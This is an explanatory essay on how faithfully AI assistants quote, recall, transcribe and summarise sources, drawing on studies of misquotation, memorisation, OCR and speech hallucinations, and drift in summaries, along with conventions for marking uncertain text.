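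Two models appear in more than one of these studies, which helps in looking for the cause. The figures below use each study's more lenient count. Differences in spacing don't count against a quotation in any of the three studies, and ellipses don't in the first two.

| Study | Text | What the instruction asked for | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | English guidelines | A verbatim passage copied from the section | 97.4% | not tested |
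| Kartáč and colleagues | English journal articles | "Quote excerpt text" | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| Chen and Ou | Chinese interviews | Concerns drawn from the parent's own words | 46.9% | 95.0% |

Chinese may have caused problems for particular models, but it cannot fully explain the errors, because two of the four models accurately copied about 95 per cent of their quotations from the same interviews. Ignoring punctuation raises the share of accurate quotations to 59.4 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, so punctuation accounted for some of their errors. Unfamiliar material probably does not explain GPT-5.4's errors, because GPT-5.4 wrote the synthetic interviews.

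Models differ in how exactly they quote, but their ranking changes with the source. GPT-5.4 was ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 on the veterinary articles but far behind it on the interviews.

The wording of the instruction most likely caused the drop. Chen and Ou did not tell the models to copy exactly, and they think their results show how each model interpreted the request. DeepSeek's model apparently took "the parent's own words" literally, while GPT-5.4 apparently took the phrase as permission to tidy the wording. Consistent with this, when they trained Breeze-7B, a small Taiwanese model, on 582 example plans, its share of exact quotations rose from 7 of 28 to 17 of 21 under the same instruction. The quotations in the expert-checked examples were all exact, so the model could learn from them that the field was meant for exact quotations.

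This is still an inference. The interviews contain fillers and self-corrections, which are more tempting to tidy than the text of a printed guideline, and Chen and Ou ran Gemini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. There were also only ten interviews. Nobody in these studies gave one model the same text twice and changed only whether they asked for exact words. Until someone does, a user who needs exact words should ask for them and check the result.

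### A string match, step by step

All three studies checked their quotations with ordinary software, on the same principle as searching a document for a phrase. But a plain search would reject many accurate quotations because of a curly apostrophe or a line break. Zhang and colleagues used rules that avoid this.

Suppose the source is the BBC's report of what Sharon Graham said, which includes the words "our members can’t afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". An assistant shortens this to "Our members can't afford ... savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". The check proceeds as follows:

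1. Search for the quotation as it stands. This fails, because the assistant has capitalised "our", straightened the apostrophe and cut two words.
2. Normalise both texts: make everything lower case, turn curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones, reduce every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space, and remove footnote numbers and bullets. Search again. Only the ellipsis now stands in the way.
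3. Split the quotation at the ellipsis into "our members can't afford" and "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Look for each piece in the source, in that order. Both are there, so the quotation passes.

Perplexity's version, in which the members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", fails because normalising does not turn "cannot withstand" into "can't afford" and there is no ellipsis at which to split. The software reports only that the words are missing. It gives the same result for a close paraphrase, a complete fabrication and a correct quotation from a different article.

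The allowances that rescue honest quotations can also let bad ones through. Consider this version of Ada Lovelace's sentence:

> "The Analytical Engine has ... pretensions whatever to originate anything."

Both pieces occur in her sentence in the right order, so it passes, although the cut removed "no" and reversed her meaning. Zhang and colleagues also ignore any piece shorter than ten characters, so a stray "never" between two ellipses would go unchecked. This can hardly have affected their results, because quotations with ellipses made up at most about 2 per cent of the total for every model except GPT-4.1 mini. It would matter more for a model that shortens quotations as often as GPT-5.4 did in the veterinary study.

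Normalising carries similar but smaller risks. Chen and Ou used a standard scheme called NFKC, which treats different forms of a character as equal. This is sensible for Chinese text, where letters and digits come in two widths, but it also turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary one, so a laboratory result of 100,000 written as "10⁵" would match "105".

String matching can't catch two of the EBU's four failures. The words "balanced and fair" appear in the source that ChatGPT cited, so they pass even though ChatGPT attributed them to Zelensky. The other failure is a sentence copied without quotation marks, which software that looks for quotation marks doesn't check.

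### Letting software copy the words

A string match finds a misquotation after the model has written it. Developers can also build a system that prevents the model from writing one.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind did this with GopherCite, a model that answered questions and backed each answer with a quotation from a web page. While the model wrote the quotation, the program allowed it only those tokens that continued a passage of the page. Let *A* be the set of tokens that follow the words quoted so far somewhere in the source, together with the marker that ends the quotation. The program replaces the model's probability *p* for each token *v* with

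p′(v) = p(v) ÷ (the sum of p(u) over all u in A), if v is in A, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise.

If the model has copied "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions" from Lovelace's note, it must either write the next word in the source, "whatever", or end the quotation. It cannot skip ahead to "to originate", as Turing did. The restriction controls only the wording. The developers used human preferences to train the model to choose good evidence.

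A simpler method is to have software copy the quotations that accompany the model's answer directly from the source documents, so the model has no opportunity to change them. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, describes this pattern, which the developer Matt Yeung called "deterministic quoting" in 2024. Willison thought it was a great idea but found that building it took sophisticated prompts and complicated code.

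Anthropic has since built a version of it into the programming interface for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the feature's documentation, it works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into sentences. A developer who wants larger or smaller units, such as the turns of an interview, can supply them instead.
2. Claude writes its answer and, for each claim it takes from the documents, adds a reference in a standard format to one or more consecutive sentences.
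3. Software converts the reference into the text of those sentences and their location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file and a page number in a PDF.

Because software supplies the passage, Anthropic does not charge for it as model output. The company guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", so an invented passage cannot appear in the field for cited text. In Anthropic's launch announcement (2025), the head of the financial software firm Endex said the feature had cut its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10 per cent to zero. This is a customer's testimonial, with no account of how the firm counted, but one would expect this result from the design.

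The guarantee covers only the extracted passage, not the sentence Claude writes beside it. When Willison tried the feature on his own review of AI in 2024, the extract accurately reproduced his statement that 18 organisations had models "on the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard" that ranked above the original GPT-4. Claude's accompanying sentence repeated the number but left out the leaderboard, so it presented a ranking on one website as a general fact. That sentence is a paraphrase, and readers can see what it omitted only if the developer displays the extract. The feature also doesn't check words that Claude puts in quotation marks within its own sentence.

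The guarantee also depends on the text available to the software. For a PDF, this is whatever it could extract from the file. The feature cannot cite a scanned document with no extractable text, and it cannot cite pictures. A valid pointer does not establish that the passage supports the claim, though Anthropic reports that in its evaluations the feature was more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant passages.

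Extraction may add little for a model that already copies well. Claude Opus 5 made no copying errors in 1,065 attempts on clean guideline text without it. Extraction is more useful to people who use small models or cannot accept even a rare false quotation. It would not by itself have closed the gap between 98.0 and 37.1 per cent. Whole sentences do give more context than fragments, though. Opus 5's quotation about aspirin begins with "should be counseled", which leaves out who should receive the advice.

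### Quotation marks, brackets and ellipses

Writers use three conventional marks to show exactly which words come from a source, and an assistant can use all three without special software.

In a quotation, the quotation marks enclose only the copied words. People also put them around titles and terms they distrust, and some prompts require them around text that isn't copied. For example, the format that Kartáč and colleagues prescribed put both the model's own claim and the excerpt supporting it in quotation marks. Readers can rely on the marks more easily if an assistant uses them only for exact words, at least when it is discussing a source.

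Square brackets enclose anything the writer has added or replaced inside a quotation. A reader who sees the quotation out of context may not know whose members Graham meant, so an assistant could write that "[Unite's] members can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Without the brackets, this would be a misquotation. A writer who keeps a source's mistake can add "[sic]" after it to show that the mistake was in the source.

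An ellipsis shows readers that something was cut but not what, so they have to trust the writer that it did not matter. The altered Lovelace quotation above follows the rules of punctuation. So would a version of Jeffrey Masson's remarks with three dots where Janet Malcolm removed the offer that would have helped him save face. An assistant should therefore not cut a negation, a condition or a limit on who the statement applies to. If the full sentence is too long, the assistant can quote a shorter part or paraphrase.

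Automatic checks can reject correct quotations that contain brackets. Zhang and colleagues' published rules allow for ellipses but not for bracketed words, so the correct quotation about "[Unite's] members" would fail, while one that silently dropped "Unite's" would pass. A check can avoid penalising the more informative version by treating a bracket as a gap, like an ellipsis, and searching for the words on either side.

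## What can an assistant reproduce from memory, and when is it reconstructing?

When someone asks for a sonnet or a page of a novel and the assistant doesn't look it up, its answer is a reconstruction. It may match the original exactly or share only its subject.

### Why models recite some texts and approximate others

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of the training text slightly more probable. A page that appears once among billions of others has little effect, but a text that appears thousands of times pushes the weights towards the same continuation until the model gives each word of the text a probability close to one.

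Models can reproduce some popular riddles from memory. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models tested completed "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word, and six did the same for "I have cities, but no houses". Models reproduced ordinary web text far less closely in two other tests. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), over 99 per cent of continuations of Portuguese web text matched the original for no more than six words. In a similar test on 965 documents in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the model rarely kept the original wording. One of the closer matches was an Estonian medical text that appeared several times in the training data, partly in translation.

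A model can also recite passages from a book that was not in its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and it could reproduce only four small parts of this one. All four were famous quotations that many websites repeat, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

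Larger models memorise more, as *ParaPO* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. Huang and colleagues (2024) linked better language modelling with more word-for-word memorisation.

Longer passages are harder to recite because each token adds another chance of error. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce a 50-token passage, about two sentences long, only about once in 200 attempts. An assistant can therefore get a famous line right and go wrong later in the same paragraph, even if both parts appeared equally often in training.

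The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may also weaken recitation. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave small models one line of a Shakespeare sonnet and checked whether they supplied the next. The raw version of Gemma 2 9B did so correctly in 20.6 per cent of cases, and the version tuned to follow instructions in 4.6 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 8.3 to 2.0 per cent. The raw and tuned versions received different prompts, which may explain part of the fall. Some developers also deliberately train against recitation, as *Apertus* (2025) describes for an open model of that name.

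### How much models recall

In their main experiment, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh tested seven models from 2025, without web search, on couplets by Hafez and Saadi, two of the best-known Persian poets. The models received the poet's name and the first half of a couplet and had to supply the second half. The table shows the percentage of couplets they completed successfully, next to the results for Shakespeare's sonnets.

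| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 0.7 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 0.2 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6 | 0.2 | not tested |

An assistant's accuracy with one poet doesn't predict its accuracy with another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recites Shakespeare almost perfectly but gets Hafez wrong 96 per cent of the time. Language alone can't explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 did far better on Hafez than on Saadi, and both poets wrote in Persian. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suspect that some poets' work appeared much more often than others' in the training data, but they cannot confirm this without access to it.

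Even these figures overstate exact recall. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh scored each line by counting the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to restore the original, then dividing by the original's length. They accepted any score up to 0.2. Turing's misquotation of Ada Lovelace would pass with a score of 0.125, because it leaves out "whatever" and a space, nine of the original's 72 characters. Leaving out "no" instead would reverse her meaning but remove only three characters, so that version would pass more easily.

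How much a model appears to have memorised can depend heavily on whether near matches count. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that about three times as many texts counted as memorised in a small model when near matches were allowed. A near match can differ from the original by a single punctuation mark. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a memorised sentence with a semicolon where the original has a comma.

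Recall of books is just as uneven. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. It had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Commercial models can store long passages too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the longest nearly exact passage each model produced from the Harry Potter book ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers were trying to extract the text, so an ordinary user would probably see much less of it. All these models are older than the current flagships, which may recall more.

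### Exact, blended and invented passages look alike

A person who half remembers a poem usually hesitates or says "something like", but a language model's wording contains no such warning. When the models in GhazalBench failed, they often invented a line, paraphrased the right one in prose or gave a line from a different poem. A reader who doesn't know the poem can't tell these from the real line.

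Blending can happen at a single word. Suppose a model's training data contain Lovelace's sentence both as she published it and as Turing misquoted it. After "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions", the model gives some probability to "whatever" and some to "to". If those probabilities are 70% and 30%, and the program picks tokens in proportion to them, about three answers in ten will contain Turing's version, which looks as authentic as Lovelace's.

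Passages that begin alike create a similar risk. According to *Muslim* (2026), an account of an Arabic voice assistant for Islamic texts, 16.5 per cent of the Quran's 6,236 verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. When a user recites such an opening, the assistant asks them to continue instead of guessing which verse they mean. General chatbots can also give the wrong reference for familiar words. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records an answer that gave "To you your religion, to me mine" as verse 29:46. The quoted words are close to verse 109:6, while 29:46 is about how to argue with the People of the Scripture.

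### Do models know how exact they are?

No published study seems to have asked models to recite passages and then say which ones they knew word for word. The closest experiment, *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), asked models to list every diary entry by a particular person. Sufficiently large models recalled the right number of entries, while smaller ones stopped early or made up extra entries. A model could pass this test and still get the wording of every entry slightly wrong.

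Models can recognise wording that they can't reproduce. GPT-5.2 completed only 2.6 per cent of Saadi's couplets, but picked the right line from three candidates 85.5 per cent of the time. An assistant might use this ability to reject a bad recollection. However, the experiment always included the correct line among the three, and an assistant reviewing its own attempts may have only wrong ones to choose from.

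The probabilities a model computes as it writes are another possible clue. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model almost never gives an unusually high probability to every token of a long training passage unless it has memorised it. An operator could log these values and warn the user when they drop. But a model that has memorised a popular misquotation would give it equally high probabilities.

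There is much more evidence about facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the correct answer. In October 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent.

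These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, so its 11 per cent applies to the other 42 per cent and amounts to four or five wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate also depends on settings such as reasoning effort. Carbon's 11 per cent is for high effort, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4 per cent for medium effort.

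A model's rate of guessing about facts may differ from its rate of guessing about wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models very often learn facts without memorising any text that states them. A model may be able to explain what Lovelace thought about machines and originality but not reproduce her sentence. If someone asks for the sentence, the model may attempt it because the subject is familiar, so it could misquote more often than it gets facts wrong. The opposite is also possible, because an assistant trained against recitation might decline to quote a text it has memorised. Until someone tests wording directly, a low guessing rate for facts is not a good reason to trust that a quotation from memory is exact.

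### Gaps in scans, recordings and web pages

Assistants also reconstruct when they have the source but can't read or hear all of it. Traditional text-recognition software often leaves visible errors, like the garbled "know" in the scan of Turing's article. Vision-language models, which generate text from an image of the page, can put a plausible word there instead. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) calls this "silent rewriting".

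In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open vision-language models with traditional software on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they changed characters on the page, all five models strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did. Tidying the text this way might help someone who only wants the gist, but it makes the output unreliable as a quotation.

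A low overall error rate can hide invented text, as *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns in its study of historical Uruguayan documents. The rate is usually measured as the share of characters that are wrong. If a model invents a four-digit year on a page of 2,000 characters, the error adds at most 0.2 percentage points to that rate, but the year may be the only thing the reader needed.

A model needs to distinguish the parts of a document it can read from the parts it can't. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Seeing is Believing?*, using artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. A small model they trained for the task scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on answering without inventing content, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

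With speech, the error rate depends heavily on the recording:

- On standard English test recordings, *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found invented text in about 0.014 per cent of samples for most of the systems it compared, or one in 7,000.
- On noisier recordings, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found rates of up to 20 per cent for two speech models.
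- On the difficult audio in *HALAS* (2026), the rate ranged from 21.4 to 43.8 per cent of utterances, depending on the system.

An older figure of about 1 per cent is still cited. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), it comes from a 2024 study of OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, by Koenecke and colleagues, who also judged about 38 per cent of the invented passages potentially harmful or misleading.

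Silence is especially difficult for Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a test on 4,421 clips without speech. Every OpenAI version of Whisper wrote words for all of them, while a Malaysian adaptation did so for only 8.5 per cent. Many of the outputs were stock phrases that the researchers had already listed, so software can delete them once it detects that a clip is silent. If they are left in, a quotation of them will pass a string match against the transcript even though nobody said the words.

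An assistant can also infer what a web page says from its title or a search excerpt. An assistant that saw only the New York Times headline *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* could reasonably report that the book contains invented quotations. It might also wrongly assume that all the disputed quotations were invented, when one was genuine but attributed to the wrong source. The assistant should say that it has seen only the headline and report only what the headline states.

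### Marks for damaged text

Editors of inscriptions and papyri have long needed to separate what they can read from what they supply. In 1931 a meeting of classical scholars in Leiden agreed on a common set of signs, now called the Leiden conventions. Suppose that a tenant uploads a scan of a lease with a stain over the notice period. Four of the signs would work like this:

| Sign | Meaning | In the lease |
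|---|---|---|
| Letters in square brackets | The letters are lost and the editor has restored them | th[irty] days |
| Dots in square brackets | Letters are lost and the editor has not restored them, with one dot for each | th[....] days |
| A dot under a letter | The letter is damaged and would be ambiguous without its context | thirtỵ days |
| Letters in round brackets | The editor has expanded an abbreviation | no(tice) |

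The signs let the reader judge the restoration. The tenant can tell from the brackets in "th[irty] days" that only "th" is visible and the number is a guess. The four dots in "th[....] days" give some evidence for that guess, because a gap of about four letters fits "thirty" better than "three" or "thirteen".

Most people who ask about a lease have never seen these conventions, and square brackets usually mean something else to them. Sharon Graham did not say the bracketed word in "[Unite's] members", whereas the bracketed letters in "th[irty]" were presumably on the page before the stain. An assistant should therefore explain its brackets or use a sentence instead: "The scan shows 'th' and then a stain. The word is probably 'thirty', but I'd check the original." For speech, "[inaudible]" serves the same purpose as the dots.

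All of these marks depend on whether the assistant can identify which letters or words it made out. A vision-language model that has silently replaced a word will not put brackets around it. The conventions also don't suit text recalled from training, which has no surviving letters to build on. If an assistant bracketed three doubtful words in a recalled poem, the brackets would imply that the rest was certain.

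### Marks for recalled text

An assistant should label the whole of a recalled passage "from memory, wording may differ". It should leave out quotation marks unless it has checked the words against a copy.

Suppose that a user asks an assistant without web access what Lovelace wrote straight after her sentence about originating anything. The assistant half remembers the passage and answers:

Lovelace adds that the Analytical Engine can only do what we tell it to do. She says it can follow analysis but cannot discover any truths of its own.

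Lovelace wrote "It can follow analysis", but the sentence before it is close to Turing's restatement of her objection, and the words after it are a loose paraphrase. The quotation marks present all of this as hers. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would help as little as Steven Rosenbaum's disclosure did.

A better answer would be:

> I'm working from memory, so the wording may differ. Lovelace goes on to say that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do, and that it can follow an analysis but can't anticipate new truths. Her exact words are in Note G, the last of her notes.

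This keeps her condition that we must know how to give the order, and it shows the user where to check. If the assistant could open the note, it could drop the label and quote her: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Putting "from memory" in front of the first version would make the answer more honest, but it would not be enough if the quotation marks stayed. The Supreme Court accepted in *Masson* that an acknowledgement of this kind can change what readers expect of quotation marks. However, people copy quotations without the sentence in front of them, as Benj Edwards's notes for Ars Technica show, and the marks then falsely indicate that the wording is exact. Unquoted words are easier to recognise later as a paraphrase.

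Poetry needs more care because readers will assume that lines set out as verse are the poet's own, even without quotation marks. An assistant that can't check a couplet by Saadi should put the label directly above the lines or describe the couplet in prose. An assistant could reasonably relax this rule for a line as short and familiar as "To be, or not to be", which almost any large model will get right.

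## How far do paraphrases and summaries drift from their sources?

A string match can check a quotation, but checking a paraphrase or summary requires comparing its meaning with the source's, because the wording is meant to differ. Researchers have found ways to score that comparison, but the scores catch some kinds of drift much better than others.

### Contradictions and additions

Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year." An assistant that tells the tenant to give three months' notice contradicts the lease. If it gets the two months right but tells the tenant to send the notice by registered post, it adds a rule that isn't in the lease.

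*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, and research on summaries still relies on this distinction. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses the document's own material, while an *extrinsic* one adds material from outside it. In the paper's example, one system wrote "Former London mayor" by misusing terms from the article, and another inserted the name "Nigel", which appears nowhere in it. The paper does not count anything a reader could infer from the document as a hallucination.

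A fact added by a summary may still be true. The reference summary in the same example gave the year 2016, which was not in the article either, and a model trained on such references learns to add facts too. A reader who is curious about the subject may welcome a correct year, but adding it is unfaithful when the reader asked what the article contains.

### How researchers score a summary

A common method has three steps:

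1. A language model splits the summary into short claims.
2. A judge compares each claim with the source. The judge is either an entailment model, which researchers train to decide whether one text follows from another, or a general language model with instructions.
3. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims in the summary.

If an assistant summarises the lease as "The tenant can end the lease by giving two months' written notice", the summary makes three claims: the tenant can end the lease, the notice period is two months, and the notice must be in writing. The lease doesn't mention written notice, so the summary scores two out of three.

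Additions seem to be the more common problem. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Connecting the models to a database of medical research improved the faithfulness score by only 0.013.

The most widely cited figures for how often summaries contain hallucinations come from Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting them. Its current test uses more than 7,700 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. The articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens. About half are difficult texts, such as a passage from the technical manual of an electronic device. Each model has to summarise every article in at most a fifth of its length, using only information from the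 article. Vectara's own detector then gives each summary a single score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the rate was 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer flagship models have since replaced both. More capable models do not necessarily do better on this test. When Vectara introduced it in late 2025, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 per cent.

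These are shares of summaries, so they don't mean that a tenth of each summary is wrong. Suppose that every summary makes 20 claims, each with the same independent chance *e* of being unsupported, and that one bad claim is enough to fail it. A rate of 10.4 per cent then means that

1 − (1 − e)²⁰ = 0.104

which gives an *e* of about 0.0055, or one bad claim in roughly 180. Rates also rise with the length and difficulty of the article, so a user who wants a short email summarised should expect fewer errors than these. The detector makes mistakes of its own, and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors of this type struggle with difficult summaries.

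### What a summary leaves out

If the assistant deletes "written" from its summary of the lease, both remaining claims match the source and the score rises to 100 per cent. But the summary would still mislead a tenant in the third month, because it leaves out the rule about the first year. A strict judge might object that the tenant can't *always* end the lease, but the formula itself has no penalty for omissions, since it counts only claims in the summary.

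In a real example from the EBU's toolkit, ChatGPT told a user of the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. These numbers come from the source it cited, but researchers had enough data to assess climate change's effect on only 29 of the 219 events, and it had intensified 25 of those.

A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would calculate 25 ÷ 219, or 11 per cent, and conclude that climate change seldom matters. But climate change intensified 25 of the 29 events that researchers could assess, or 86 per cent. Its effect on the other 190 is unknown, so the share for all 219 could be anything from 11 per cent, if it intensified none of those 190, to 98 per cent, if it intensified all of them. The assistant needed only a few more words: "Of 219 events, 29 had enough data to assess, and climate change intensified 25 of those."

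How much can a summary safely leave out? Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, describe the value of a summary of length *L* as

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) ÷ C(L)

where *R* is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, *C* is the attention it costs to read and *U* is whether the reader can act on it at all. Shortening a summary at first raises its value, because the cost falls faster than the reader's understanding. At some length, the summary loses the conditions that make its claims valid, and *U* collapses. Spitale and Germani have not measured these curves, but their main point is convincing: the safe length depends on the reader's question. "Aspirin did worse than enoxaparin" may be enough for a researcher deciding whether to read a trial of drugs against blood clots, but not for a doctor choosing one.

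They also raise an objection to their own argument, that people without an AI summary would often read nothing rather than an expert's summary. In a study they cite, ten physicians judged clinical summaries from the best adapted models equivalent to those by medical experts in 45 per cent of cases and better in 36 per cent.

A single word can also shift the meaning. ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, a possible candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, lacked "experience". The evaluator from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE said the source suggested he lacked "preparation", and called the difference very relevant. A politician can prepare for an office he has never held, so he can lack experience without lacking preparation. An automatic judge could easily accept one word for the other, because they often appear in similar sentences.

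### Conclusions that become broader

ChatGPT told a BBC evaluator that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Summaries of research often widen a finding in a similar way. For example, a summary might state that a drug works when the trial tested it only in certain patients, at certain doses and for a certain time.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

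- A statement about a whole category replaces one about the people in the study.
- The present tense replaces the past. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- A recommendation replaces a finding, as when "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend it".

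Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one when the prompt simply asked for a summary, told the model to work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
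| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the first three models worse and helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. However, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differed by one summary in a hundred and fell on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. The evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better is therefore very weak.

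Some of the changes are harmless. "Surgery is associated with a lower risk" is a normal way to report that surgery *was* associated with one, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. But they applied the same rules to summaries of the same articles that specialists wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and those were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Writers in a university press office might have done worse than the specialists.

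Some changes in summaries could affect treatment. According to the conclusion of one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and nothing in the abstract's conclusion supports the word "safe".

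No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on newer models. *Generics in science communication*, a later survey, found that language models rated general scientific claims more highly than either laypeople or experts did. The models may use such claims too freely because they overrate them, which could explain the earlier results.

### Hedges that disappear

The closest available test of newer models is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), in which Belem, Wu and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences and checked whether the new versions sounded more or less certain. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model's paraphrase said the disease was the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too early.

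The table gives the results for the largest model the researchers tested from each of three companies. The models rewrote scientific findings as news and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports.

| Model | News: certainty changed | News: more certain | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
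| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

All three models made radiology findings more certain more often than less certain, though the imbalance was smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for the other two, where it was large. With news, GPT-5.4 did the opposite and made 31 per cent of the findings less certain. News style explains part of the change, since journalists' own versions of the same findings also changed the certainty in 23.9 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because those journalists had other information and other aims.

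GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, made these judgments without being told which text was the original. Its judgments were closer to the average of 129 human raters than a typical rater's were, but the raters often disagreed with each other, so readers evidently differ in how much doubt they think "suggests" expresses. The rates were lower for whole documents, at 15 to 25 per cent of the claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences in radiology reports. However, Belem and colleagues tested only smaller models on whole documents and validated the method less thoroughly for them.

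Telling models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty reduced the share of news sentences with changed certainty from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent on average. In the remaining errors, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often. This is a better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got from asking for accuracy, but a user would still have to compare the hedges with those in the source.

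The two studies conflict on whether it also helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, while Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more frequent. They measured different things with different models, so neither result supports a general rule about temperature.

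### Summaries of summaries

Assistants increasingly work from text that an assistant wrote. For example, one agent might summarize documents for a second agent that drafts an email, or a single agent might condense a long conversation so that it can continue. Any error in the summary then becomes part of the source for whatever the assistant writes next.

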